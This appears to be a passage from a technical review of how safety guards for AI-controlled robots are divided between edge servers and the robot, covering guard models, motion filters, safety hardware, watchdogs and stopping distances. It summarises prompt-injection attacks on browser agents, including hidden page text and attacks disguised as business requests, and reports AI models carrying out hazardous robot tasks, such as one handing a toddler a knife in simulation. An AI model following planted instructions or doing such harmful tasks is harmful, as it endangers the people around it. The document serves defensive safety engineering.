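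Small guards also run on phones, whose limits on power and memory resemble those of a small robot. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a text filter with 15 million parameters that checks a prompt before a language model on the phone answers it. The check took about 135 milliseconds on average across three phones. That is more than five times as long as DistilBERT took on a desktop computer, although DistilBERT has over four times as many parameters. Timings from a desktop or a phone are therefore a poor guide to how fast a guard will run on a robot.

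LiteLMGuard correctly filtered 94% of the prompts in one test, but every prompt in that test was harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Its accuracy of almost 98% on a balanced set of acceptable and unacceptable questions is better evidence, although its developers put that set together themselves. The filter accepts only text, so it would miss visual hazards like the drum by the heater.

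A robot maker can also combine several imperfect checks. SAFESHIELD (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) uses only existing detectors, organised around a language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small enough to run locally. The system decides whether to admit a request, how to handle it, whether retrieved documents can support an answer and whether to release the answer. In a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, it blocked 88% of the harmful ones, compared with 69% when the language model relied on its own refusals, but it allowed only 89.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 98.5% for the model alone.

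Zhou and colleagues also tested the system with rejections recorded but not enforced. The share of harmful requests that got through rose from 18.5% to 46%, even though the admission checks produced the same verdicts as before. The test did not involve a robot, but the same mistake is easy to make on one, for example if a guard logs its warnings while the motor controller keeps running.

Rejecting requests early also saved time. On a set of 400 harmful prompts, SAFESHIELD took 0.3 seconds on average with its input check and 4 seconds without it, because the check rejected most of them. The saving would be much smaller in a warehouse, where nearly every order is harmless and has to go through all the stages.

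### Filtering motions

A shield can run much faster than any of these models because it calculates with only a few numbers. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a model checks the meaning of the robot's actions about once a second, while a "semantically blind" filter checks its motions about 100 times a second.

Many such filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which measures the safety margin. It is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows only motions that satisfy this condition:

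dh/dt + a·h ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and *a* is a positive number the engineer chooses. The margin may shrink no faster than *a* times its current value. A robot far from the limit can approach it quickly, but must slow down as it gets closer and may not go past it.

Suppose the cart drives straight towards a person who is standing still, and the engineer wants at least 0.5 metres between them. If *d* is the distance in metres, the margin is h = d − 0.5. When the cart approaches at speed *v*, the distance shrinks by *v* metres every second, so dh/dt = −v. With a = 1 per second, the condition becomes:

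−v + (d − 0.5) ≥ 0, so v ≤ d − 0.5

At 2 metres from the person, the cart may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second, its normal speed. At 1 metre the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at half a metre the cart has to stop. If the VLA outputs a speed of 1.5 metres per second at 1 metre, the filter reduces it to 0.5. If the VLA outputs 0.3, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The right value of *a* depends on the brakes. With a = 2, the cart could keep its full speed until it was 1.25 metres from the person, but it would have to brake twice as hard as with a = 1. On a wet floor that allowed it to slow by only 1 metre per second each second, it would take 1.1 metres to stop, less than 15 centimetres from the person. With a = 1, on the same floor, it would start braking at 2 metres and stop almost 0.9 metres away.

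The filter also needs the person's velocity. Someone who walks towards the cart at 1.6 metres per second closes the distance even if the cart stands still. At 2 metres, the cart's speed limit would be 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 metres per second, so the cart should already be backing away.

AEGIS, described in *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), adds a filter of this kind to an existing VLA without retraining it. A vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to name the object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. Another model finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure its position and shape. AEGIS encloses the object and the robot's gripper each in an ellipsoid, a smooth egg-like shape that simplifies the calculation, and derives *h* from the gap between the two. At each step, it changes the VLA's command only as much as needed to satisfy the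 condition.

The test of AEGIS covered 1,600 simulated episodes in which a robot arm had to move household objects past obstacles. When the arm had its full range of movement, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. When the gripper could change position but not rotate, the share rose from 18.7% to 77.9%. With full movement, the filter also raised the share of tasks completed from 57.8% to 67.5%. One reason is that a knocked-over obstacle may hide the object the arm needs to pick up.

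The filter's calculation took 0.36 milliseconds per step on a powerful desktop graphics chip, about a forty-seventh of the time the VLA needed. This excludes the models that name and locate the obstacle, which would probably take far more time than the filter on a robot's computer.

AEGIS has a mathematical proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, but the arm still hit something in nearly a third of the episodes with full movement. The proof assumes that the ellipsoids enclose the gripper and the obstacle. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, in which the system picked the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. The filter also protects only the gripper, so other parts of the arm can hit something.

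A filter may also leave the robot stuck. As *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) points out, a filter like AEGIS can block an unsafe motion but can't propose a better route, and the drawbacks grow with each intervention. AEGIS raised the overall completion rate, but lowered it from 54.3% to 46.3% in the longest tasks when the arm had its full range of movement. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, after which the VLA behaved erratically. A planner that accounts for obstacles from the start can avoid some of these interventions, but the filter is still needed for obstacles that appear later.

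A motion filter cannot distinguish a knife from a spoon, so it would let the robot hold out either one to a person in the same way. An engineer could set a larger distance for knives, but another component would have to recognise the knife and switch the filter to that distance.

Distance limits are also unsuitable when the robot has to touch someone or something, such as when it takes a box from a worker's hands. A controller can limit force instead. Li and colleagues describe controllers that make an arm behave like a spring with a damper, so that it yields when pushed. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, a hand that holds the gripper 5 centimetres from its target feels a steady force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of flour. Lower stiffness reduces this force but makes the arm less precise.

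### Separate safety hardware

Small guard models and motion filters often share a computer with the VLA, so one crash, overload or power failure can disable them all. A safety controller has its own processor and program, and is wired directly to the scanner, stop buttons and motor drives. In many designs, two processors run the same check and the controller stops the robot if their results differ. Some chips contain a smaller version, a "safety island" with its own processors, like the one in NVIDIA's forklift system.

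Separating the safety controller from the cart's main computer works only if the controller also has its own source of information. If it gets the cart's speed from the main computer, a software error there can make a fast cart appear slow. A separate wheel sensor avoids this.

Kurshan, Xie and Franzon (2025), in *3D Guard-Layer*, propose separate hardware that could also run AI models. They would stack a second layer of silicon on or under the chip that runs the main AI model, or place the two side by side on a shared base. Thousands of tiny connections would let this guard layer monitor the main chip's temperature, power use and activity. For example, unusual activity in the part of the chip that handles images might indicate an attack through the camera.

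The guard layer would also run "shadow" models, which process the robot's sensor data in parallel with the main model and in some versions use different sensors. If the main model appears from the results to have failed or been tampered with, the guard layer would switch control to a shadow model. This switch, called failover, would not need a network because the shadow models are already on the robot. Kurshan and colleagues use the term "edge AI" for AI that runs on the device itself.

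The evidence so far consists of estimates of size and cost. In the one stacking arrangement that needs extra vertical wiring through the main chip, the wiring would take up less than 0.5% of the area of the commercial chips the researchers considered. Manufacturing costs would rise by 3.75% for mid-range and expensive systems and by almost 60% for the cheapest. The researchers did not build a prototype or measure how many attacks the design would detect or how quickly and safely control would pass to a shadow model.

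Failover would be the hardest part to get right. When two models disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong, and switching to the wrong one could cause an accident. A common-cause failure, such as a dirty lens on a shared camera, could also make both models wrong without causing a disagreement. Kurshan and colleagues also want the guard layer to keep learning about new attacks. That could help it stay current, but it would be harder to verify than a safety controller with a fixed program.

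### Slow updates and physical access

A guard on the robot can become outdated. Nakka and colleagues acknowledge that LiteLMGuard does not learn continuously and may misjudge kinds of prompts missing from its training data. An updated guard model has to be installed on every cart, and until then, carts in the same warehouse follow different rules. The new model also has to fit on the oldest computer in the fleet, and someone has to check that it does not slow down the VLA.

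Updates are easier if the rules are separate from the model. SAFESHIELD keeps its rules and thresholds in configuration files, so an engineer can change them without retraining anything. A cart could download a new rule in a moment, while a guard with half a billion parameters takes up about half a gigabyte even at 8 bits per weight. But a rule can help only with hazards the guard already recognises, so a new rule about solvents will have no effect if the model can't identify a solvent label.

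A guard on the robot is also easier to reach physically than one on an edge server. The server can stand in a locked room, but a cart spends its day among workers, visitors and delivery drivers. Someone who opens the cart may be able to replace its software, disconnect a sensor or copy the guard model. A copied model is useful to an attacker, who can search it for mistakes without anyone noticing, because the other carts probably run the same one.

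Attackers can also make a chip produce wrong results by interfering with its power supply or electromagnetic surroundings, according to Kurshan and colleagues. Compressing a model may make such faults more damaging, because one wrong bit in a 4-bit weight, which has only 16 possible values, can shift the value by half its range. Huang, Li and colleagues contrast this with 32-bit weights, where most single-bit errors have almost no effect, although an error in certain bits can change the value far more. Manufacturers can reduce these risks with a sealed case, encrypted storage and a start-up check that the software is genuine. That check will not detect a fault that someone causes while the robot is driving, so a safety controller on separate hardware must still be able to stop the robot.

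## How the work and the authority are divided between server and robot

Engineers who put guards on both an edge server and the robot must decide which computer does which checks, and which answer counts when the two disagree. Dividing the checks mainly affects speed, but the rule for settling disagreements can change the number of missed hazards severalfold, even if neither guard improves.

| Division of work | What the server does | What the robot does | What remains if the server goes silent |
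|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and filtering | Predicts which motions will work best | Rejects forbidden motions and carries out the best of the rest | The robot's own choice of motion, still filtered |
| Setting and enforcing limits | Turns rules and context into limits | Keeps every motion within the limits | The last limits received, which may be out of date |
| Local check, then remote check | Judges whatever the robot's guard has not settled | Settles the easy cases quickly | Verdicts on the easy cases only |

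Researchers have tested ranking with a simulated robot arm and the local-then-remote check in web browsers. RoboGuard used a real robot to test limits set by a separate model, but its language model ran in the cloud.

### The server ranks motions and the robot filters them

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, published in August 2026, describes a system in which a server can recommend motions but only the robot can permit them. At each step, the robot generates 16 candidate motions, drawing on a VLA, a conventional motion planner and a library of ready-made skills such as gripping or opening. A learned model predicts how far each motion would advance the task over the next two seconds and how likely the robot would be to collide, get stuck or fail. It also estimates how uncertain these predictions are.

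The system combines the estimates into one cost for each motion:

J = −w₁·progress + w₂·collision + w₃·stuck + w₄·failure + w₅·uncertainty + w₆·effort

The engineers choose the weights w₁ to w₆, and the motion with the lowest cost ranks first. Because uncertainty adds to the cost, a motion with unpredictable results ranks lower even if its estimated risk is small. The robot carries out only the beginning of the chosen motion and then repeats the process.

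A shield on the robot checks the candidates separately. It rejects a motion if any of these eight things would happen:

1. The robot would pass through space that may be occupied, including a margin for sensor noise.
2. A joint would go beyond its range.
3. The robot would exceed its limits on speed or acceleration.
4. It would risk tipping over.
5. It would meet a slope or step that it cannot manage.
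6. It would end up unable to brake safely.
7. One part of it would hit another.
8. It would enter a forbidden area.

The sixth check keeps the robot where it can still stop in time, which a simple collision check does not. A cart 1 metre from a wall could drive towards it at 1.5 metres per second for half a second without hitting it, but would then have only 25 centimetres left to brake.

Under the study's central rule, "shield dominance", the robot carries out only motions that pass the shield, however wrong the prediction model is. The ranking can reorder the permitted motions but can't add one. This follows from the design, and engineers can test it. If a confident prediction can ever get a rejected motion carried out, they have built the system incorrectly. A heavy collision penalty in the cost formula would not give the same assurance, because a model that wrongly predicted almost no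 risk could still rank a dangerous motion first.

As with any shield, the guarantee covers only what the checks account for. They would miss a glass door that the depth sensor cannot detect, or a person who steps into the path just after the check. The system also has no semantic guard, so neither the ranking nor the shield would rule out leaving the drum beside the heater unless someone had marked the area as forbidden.

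#### When the ranking arrives late

The robot never waits for the server. It uses the latest ranking it has, and if that ranking is too old or the connection fails, it goes back to its own preferred motion and passes that through the shield. It may work less well, but the eight checks still apply. If no candidate passes, the robot brakes using a manoeuvre that engineers verified in advance. It can then back up to where it last had a permitted motion, generate a larger set of candidates, or request that a person take over by remote control.

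The researchers timed the system with the prediction model running on a Jetson Orin and then on a server with a powerful desktop graphics card, connected by a gigabit local network.

| Measurement | Everything on the robot | With the server |
|---|---|---|
| Median decision time | 590 ms | 165 ms |
| 99th percentile of decision time | 870 ms | 310 ms |
| Shield's checking time | 14 ms | 14 ms |
| Network round trip, median and 99th percentile | None | 9 and 41 ms |
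| Timeouts | 0% | 0.4% |
| Power used on the robot | 48 W | About 14 W |

The robot spends most of the 590 milliseconds predicting the results of 16 motions, at 31 milliseconds each, compared with 7 milliseconds each on the server. At 1.5 metres per second, the cart would travel about 90 centimetres during a typical decision on the robot and 25 centimetres with the server's help. The shield always runs on the robot, so the cart would travel only 2 centimetres during its checks in either arrangement. Moving the predictions to the server would also save the cart about 270 watt-hours over an eight-hour shift, although the server draws 310 watts.

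A timeout occurs when a decision takes more than 300 milliseconds. The reported timeout rate of 0.4% conflicts with the reported 99th percentile of 310 milliseconds, which means at least 1% of decisions exceeded the limit. If the cart made decisions back to back, a 0.4% rate would mean a timeout about every 40 seconds, and a 1% rate about every 16 seconds. A moving robot on Wi-Fi or 5G would probably time out more often, since delays vary more on those networks than on the one tested.

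#### What the ranking and the shield each added

The researchers then tested the parts separately and together. A simulated robot arm attempted ten long tasks, with 600 episodes for each setup.

| Setup | Tasks completed | Episodes with a collision | Episodes in which the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Simple collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% |
| Full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% |
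| Ranking alone | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Random choice, with the shield | 31% | 7% | 22% |
| Ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% |
| Perfect ranking, with the shield | 74% | 1% | 4% |

The shield alone cut collisions from 18% to 4%, and ranking alone cut them to 9%. Using both cut them to 3%, but that was 18 collisions instead of the 24 with the shield alone, which could easily be chance. The study reports no significance test for this difference.

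Adding the ranking to the shield raised the share of completed tasks from 55% to 62%. If the ranking made no difference, a gap this large would appear in only about 1.4% of such experiments (p ≈ 0.014). The combined system also completed more tasks than the ranking alone, 62% against 59%, but this difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.29). Collisions occurred in 9% of episodes (54) with the ranking alone and 3% (18) with the combined system, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The experiment therefore supports using the shield for safety and the ranking for completing tasks.

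The study argues that a shield without ranking hinders progress because the simple collision check lowered the completion rate from 54% to 53%, but a drop of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. The share of episodes in which the robot got stuck is better evidence. It rose from 12% to 17% with the full shield and fell to 9% when the ranking helped the robot choose among the permitted motions.

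With the same shield checking its motions, the robot collided in 7% of episodes when it chose motions at random and still collided in 1% when it chose perfectly. A shield therefore works best when the model choosing the motions already behaves fairly well.

The researchers did not test the system on a real robot. They measured collisions and delays in separate experiments, so the results don't show how the collision rate changes when rankings arrive late. It is also hard to tell how well the prediction model detects collisions, because the published miss rates don't match the threshold used. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of collisions, any detector should miss about 10%, even one that guesses at random, but the published miss rates are 14% for the model and 88% for random guessing.

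The model's collision probabilities were fairly reliable. On average, they differed from the actual frequency of collisions by 4 percentage points, compared with 14 for a version without special training to make them reliable. An engineer who wants to reject every motion with a collision risk above 10% needs probabilities that closely match how often collisions happen.

#### How old the server's information can be

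Some information from a server stays useful for much longer than 300 milliseconds. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* splits a VLA, rather than a guard, between the cloud and the robot. During training, the system received old cloud information paired with current camera images, so the robot learned to take the general task from the cloud and the details from its own camera. In simulation, it still completed 64 to 78% of tasks when the cloud information was up to 40 control steps old, while an earlier method designed for delays completed at most 6%.

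The developers also tested their system on a real arm with one second of extra network delay. It succeeded in 8 of 10 static trials and 7 of 10 dynamic ones, while the earlier method failed every time. These few trials suggest a way to divide a guard between server and robot. The server can supply facts that stay true for hours, such as that a drum contains solvent. The robot has to check for itself, whenever its sensors allow, anything that can change in a second, such as whether someone is standing behind the shelf.

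### The server sets limits and the robot enforces them

A server can also interpret a scene and turn that interpretation into limits that a shield can enforce, much as RoboGuard turns general rules into constraints on a plan. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child enters and walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing there with the pan.

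They propose that the semantic guard should instead send the motion filter a keep-out zone around the child. The zone would extend 1 metre, rather than the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision, because the pan could burn the child. The filter would slow the robot, steer it around the child and choose a place farther away to put the pan down. The semantic guard would stop the plan only if the filter reported that it could not keep that distance.

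Kim and colleagues do not assign the two parts to particular computers, but the division suits a server and a robot well because the message between them can be very short. In the earlier motion-filter example, a cart 2 metres from a person could drive at up to 1.5 metres per second. If the server recognised the cart's load as dangerous, it would have to send only one number, raising the required distance from 0.5 metres to 1 metre, and the filter would lower the cart's maximum speed to 1 metre per second.

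The limit has to refer to something the robot can measure. "Keep 1 metre from people" works if the robot can detect people. "Do not hand over a knife blade first" also requires the robot to know which way the blade points. If the connection drops, limits for fixed places, such as a ban on solvents near the heater, remain useful, but a zone around a child soon becomes wrong unless the robot tracks the child with its own sensors.

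A limit can also convey uncertainty. Kim and colleagues advise against reducing uncertainty to a single risk score, which would make the robot equally cautious everywhere. If the only uncertainty is how far a shelf sticks out into the aisle, the guard can send a larger zone around that shelf, and the robot can drive normally elsewhere. They argue for this design and illustrate it with examples, but they did not build or test it.

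### A quick local check before a slow remote one

In the third arrangement, a small guard near the user decides the easy cases and passes the rest to a larger guard on a server. In *The Cognitive Firewall*, Lan and Kaul (2026) tested this arrangement on browser agents, language-model programs that read web pages and act on them. An attacker can plant instructions on a page to make an agent leak data or delete something. In this study, "edge" means the user's own device, and the server is in the cloud.

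The system has three layers. A filter on the user's device looks for text that a page hides from human readers. An 8-billion-parameter language model on the server then looks for manipulation in the visible text and plans the agent's actions. Finally, a guard on the device checks each action against fixed rules, such as a list of permitted websites and a ban on changes during tasks that only require reading.

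Lan and Kaul tested it on 677 attacks, mixed with harmless tasks. The local filter took 0.06 milliseconds on average and blocked 89 attacks, or 13.1%. It performed poorly even on the kind it was designed to catch, attacks with hidden text, which numbered about 240. The remote step took about 288 milliseconds and blocked another 323 attacks, so 39% still got past both. The fixed rules then stopped all but six, or 0.88% of all attacks, but they also blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks. As with the robot arm, the simple check at the end improved safety the most.

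The time saved by a local check depends on how many requests it settles. Let *t*₁ be the time for the local check, *t*₂ the time for the remote check, and *p* the share of requests that the local guard settles by itself. The average time per request is:

T = t₁ + (1 − p)·t₂

For the attacks in the test, this gives 0.06 + 0.869 × 288, or about 250 milliseconds, compared with 288 without the filter. The saving almost disappears in ordinary use because the filter can block requests but can't approve them, so every harmless request still goes to the server. In a warehouse, where nearly all orders are harmless, *p* would be close to zero.

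The browser filter is so fast that it adds almost no delay even when the remote check is still needed. A language-model guard on a robot takes longer. According to the formula, a local check saves time only if *p* is greater than *t*₁/*t*₂. If the local guard took 135 milliseconds, as LiteLMGuard did on phones, and the remote check took 288 milliseconds, the local guard would have to decide at least 47% of all orders without the server. In a warehouse, it could do that only by approving harmless orders itself, and it would also approve some hazardous ones by mistake.

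### Whose approval is final

Suppose 1,000 hazardous orders reach a cart. The local guard rejects 620, marks 300 as uncertain and wrongly approves 80. The remote guard misses 5% of the hazards it checks.

If the local guard's approval is final, the remote guard checks only the 300 unsure cases and misses 15 of them. Together with the 80 that the local guard approved, 95 hazards get through, or 9.5%. If the remote guard instead checks everything that the local guard has not rejected, it receives 380 hazards and misses 19, or 1.9%. The guards are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the local guard's approval is final.

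The real improvement may be smaller, because both guards may miss the same hazards. If the remote guard missed half of the 80 hazards that the local guard approved, 55 would get through in total, which is still fewer than 95. An extra check that can only reject orders cannot increase the number of hazards that get through.

Having the server check every order is safer but slower. Suppose the local check takes 20 milliseconds and the remote one 300, and the local guard confidently approves 80% of harmless orders. If the local guard's approval is final, a harmless order takes 80 milliseconds on average. If the server checks every order, a harmless one takes 320, and the server has five times as many of them to check, which lengthens its queue. The cart can sometimes avoid the wait by starting to drive towards the drum while the server checks what the cart plans to do there.

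#### Layers that can only add limits

The safer arrangement follows a general rule: each layer may add limits, but none may lift a limit set by another. A layer that works this way is a restrict-only layer. If *A* is the set of actions that a layer permits, the robot may do only what both layers permit:

A(allowed) = A(robot) ∩ A(server)

For example, if the robot's shield allows 1 metre per second and the server allows 1.5, the cart drives at no more than 1. If the server allows 0.5, the cart slows to 0.5. A wrong answer from the server can slow or stop the cart unnecessarily, but can't make it exceed the shield's limit. Shield dominance has the same effect, because the ranking can't permit anything.

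The browser system does not fully follow this rule. Its final guard is stricter for read-only tasks, but it relies on an earlier classification of the task. In one test, Lan and Kaul disguised 100 attacks as ordinary business requests. Two succeeded because the system had classified the tasks as allowing changes, which relaxed the fixed rules. A restrict-only design would keep the strict rules by default and let only a trusted source, such as the user, relax them. Lan and Kaul suggest asking the user to confirm ambiguous or high-impact actions.

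Guards that can only restrict the robot reduce the work it gets done, because their false stops add up. If the robot's guard wrongly stops 3% of harmless orders and the server's guard 5%, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop 1 − 0.97 × 0.95, or almost 8%, of harmless orders. With 1,000 harmless orders a day, that is about 79 false stops, and each may need a worker's attention. Neither guard can cancel the other's stop. A ceiling camera may show that the "person" in the cart's path is a hanging plastic sheet, but the server can't tell the cart to continue. NVIDIA's forklift system avoids some stops of this kind by letting a server lift certain limits.

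Safety margins can add up in the same way. If the server and the robot each add half a metre for the same uncertainty about a person's position, the cart may no longer fit through an aisle that is wide enough. Kim and colleagues call this stacked conservatism and recommend that the guards coordinate. In the hot-pan example, the semantic guard accepts the plan on condition that the filter can keep the robot 1 metre from the child. This is compatible with the restrict-only rule because the semantic guard chooses a milder limit of its own and does not change the filter's limits. However, the child's safety then depends on the filter's estimate of where the child is.

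### Where Google DeepMind puts semantic safety

Google DeepMind makes VLAs that can run entirely on a robot, so it has had to consider where to put their semantic guard. The model card for its *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a VLA that outputs only movements, so it can't produce harmful text, but it also can't refuse an order in words.

The card recommends several layers of protection around the model. A separate "embodied reasoning" model, which interprets physical scenes, should handle semantic safety, while low-level controllers should handle collisions, balance and force. Each robot should also have safety functions suited to its hardware. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* gave much the same advice for the previous version.

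The 2026 card does not specify where the reasoning model should run. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the first version, it wrote that it handled semantic and content safety through the Live API, an online service for Google's Gemini models. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a newer reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is available through the online platform Google AI Studio. A robot maker that used these services would run its VLA on the robot and its semantic guard in the cloud. If the connection failed, the robot could keep moving without a semantic check, unless the maker had added a local guard or programmed the robot to stop.

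The makers of the warehouse cart would also need to do their own tests. Google DeepMind evaluated the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, and the card excludes the risks of mobile robots.

### Separate guards or safer models

Developers could also train the robot's main model to behave safely. A well-trained model adds no delay, can find a safe way to do a task and needs less intervention from any guard.

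Li and colleagues describe one such method, SafeVLA, which rewards a model for completing tasks while limiting the harm it does:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

E means the average over many attempts, the cost measures unsafe events, and *d* is the highest average cost the developers will accept. If each collision has a cost of 1 and *d* is 0.02, the model is allowed to cause an average of one collision per 50 attempts. Training therefore reduces the average rate of harm, while a shield checks each motion.

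Recent results show that training can work well in some tests and poorly in others. In November 2026, Google reported 99.5% jailbreak resistance (resistance to attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). But models can do harm even when nobody tries to trick them.

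The company Robocurve gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2 control of real two-armed robots and asked them to perform five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused the task every time, and the other 280 trials produced only two refusals. These figures don't show how often the robots completed the hazardous tasks.

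*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared how five Claude models behaved in six everyday situations, both in text and when controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models almost always behaved safely. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the numbers are not estimates of how often this would happen in a home. But the results show that safe answers in text are weak evidence that a model will behave safely when it controls a robot.

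Kim and colleagues conclude that separate guards are necessary because serious accidents are rare in training data and a robot will meet situations that its developers did not foresee. Without a separate guard, nothing checks the main model's mistaken decisions before the motors carry them out. Engineers can also test and update a separate guard without retraining the main model.

Their argument is strongest for shields. In the simulated robot arm, a fixed set of physical checks prevented more collisions than the learned ranking did. The argument is weaker for semantic guards, which are usually large learned models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such a guard may have been trained on much of the same data as the model it checks, and may therefore make the same mistakes. A guard that misread a camera image as the Claude models did would not stop the robot from bringing the knife.

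Robots with separate guards still need safety training, since the same shield let through more than twice as many collisions when the robot chose its motions at random as when it used the ranking. A semantic guard is most useful when it has information that the main model lacks. For example, a server could look up the drum in the warehouse's stock list and find that it contains solvent, even if the label faces away from the cart's camera.

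## What the robot does when a verdict is late or missing

A robot that relies on a server for some of its checks needs a rule for when the server's answer is late or missing. The rule has to run on the robot because the connection may be down. It also has to distinguish fresh answers from old ones, because a verdict on a two-second-old image doesn't account for anyone who has stepped into the aisle since.

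### From timestamp to restart

The warehouse cart timestamps each camera image it sends, and the server returns that timestamp with its verdict. The cart can then work out the verdict's age from its own clock, even if the server's clock is wrong. If the server instead stamped the verdict when sending it, a verdict on an image that had waited a second in the queue would look new.

The cart discards any verdict older than a freshness limit, such as the 300-millisecond limit in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*. A verdict about a drum's contents can have a much longer limit than one about a person's position.

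If the cart requests a verdict only when it starts a new step, a long silence may be normal or may mean that the server has crashed. The server can remove this doubt by sending heartbeats, which are short messages sent at fixed intervals. Each heartbeat resets the cart's watchdog timer, which triggers the fallback if it runs out. The guard program itself should send the heartbeats, because a separate program might keep sending them after the guard has frozen.

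Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, describe a chain of this kind that they built at Siemens around a real robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid that carries small cubes in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a row of beams across the open side, signals a certified safety controller, which sends stop commands over industrial Wi-Fi. The messages use PROFIsafe, a protocol that adds a sequence number and a checksum so the receiver can detect lost, repeated or damaged messages. If valid messages stop arriving, a watchdog halts the robot.

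Wireless messages in the cell took 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the watchdog waited up to 192 milliseconds. A shorter wait would stop the robot sooner after a real failure, but would also stop it more often when nothing had failed. The wait could be fairly short because the G1 never left the range of its one access point. A cart that moves between radio cells could lose contact for much longer, as the phones in the university building did for 1.5 seconds, and this watchdog would halt the cart each time that happened.

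Ding and colleagues broke the connection in four ways, such as switching off the access point or stopping the safety controller, and tried each three times. The G1 reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. That is encouraging, but a robot with a 20% chance of falling in each trial would still have about a 7% chance of staying upright in all twelve.

Once the robot has stopped, a latch keeps it stopped even after the cause is gone. Suppose the cart's Wi-Fi drops out every few seconds. Without a latch, the cart would stop each time and drive off when the signal returned. A worker who thought it was broken might step in front of it to free the drum just before it started again. In the Siemens cell, a person must first clear the light curtain or release the stop button, then acknowledge the stop on a control panel.

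Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. They found that the new edition defines the restart interlock, which prevents an automatic restart, as a safety function in its own right. Part 2 of the standard (ISO, 2025) also has a section on preventing people from becoming trapped inside the guarded area. Whoever resets the robot needs to know that nobody is still inside, which is difficult from a remote control room with a partial camera view.

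### What a delay costs in distance

ISO 10218 allows people and robots to share a space under speed and separation monitoring, which requires the robot to stay far enough from a person that it can stop before contact. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition incorporated most of an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and made its methods binding. The rules for the separation distance are now in a mandatory annex.

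Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from the specification:

S = S<sub>h</sub> + S<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + C + Z<sub>d</sub> + Z<sub>r</sub>

S<sub>h</sub> is the distance the person covers before the robot has stopped. S<sub>r</sub> is how far the robot travels during its reaction time, before it starts to brake, and S<sub>s</sub> is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. The last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

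If the system does not measure the person's speed, the calculation assumes 1.6 metres per second. With a reaction time T<sub>r</sub>, a stopping time T<sub>s</sub> and a robot speed *v*, the first two terms become:

S<sub>h</sub> = 1.6 × (T<sub>r</sub> + T<sub>s</sub>)

S<sub>r</sub> = v × T<sub>r</sub>

The reaction time appears in both, because the person and the robot keep approaching each other until the brakes engage. Every extra second of delay therefore adds 1.6 + *v* metres. For the cart at 1.5 metres per second, an extra 100 milliseconds adds:

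(1.6 + 1.5) × 0.1 = 0.31 metres

ISO excludes the driving of mobile platforms from this standard, so applying its method to the cart would not prove that the cart complies with any standard.

If the cart slows by 1.5 metres per second each second, it needs one second and 0.75 metres to stop, and the person walks 1.6 metres in that time. Together, these distances come to 2.35 metres, before any delay or the allowances for reach and measurement error. The table adds three delays from earlier sections.

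| What causes the delay | Delay | Extra distance | Total without allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield on the robot | 14 ms | 0.04 m | 2.39 m |
| Slow decision with a server's help (99th percentile) | 310 ms | 0.96 m | 3.31 m |
| Average answer from a server that is busy 90% of the time | 1.6 s | 4.96 m | 7.31 m |

Real reaction times are longer, because the sensor and the controller need time too. In the Siemens cell, the light curtain took 11 milliseconds, its input module 4 to 10 and the safety controller 15 to 40.

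The formula also gives the longest delay that still lets the cart stop in time. If its scanner first detects a person 3 metres away, the cart has (3 − 2.35) / 3.1 seconds, or about 210 milliseconds, to react. The shield needs a small part of that. A typical server-assisted decision of 165 milliseconds would just fit, but one of 310 would not, and a safety calculation has to use the longest delay that can occur. So near people, only the shield and the safety-rated hardware on the cart can reliably stop it. A guard on the server can still prevent harm by judging a step before it begins, or by lowering the speed limit before the cart reaches a busy aisle.

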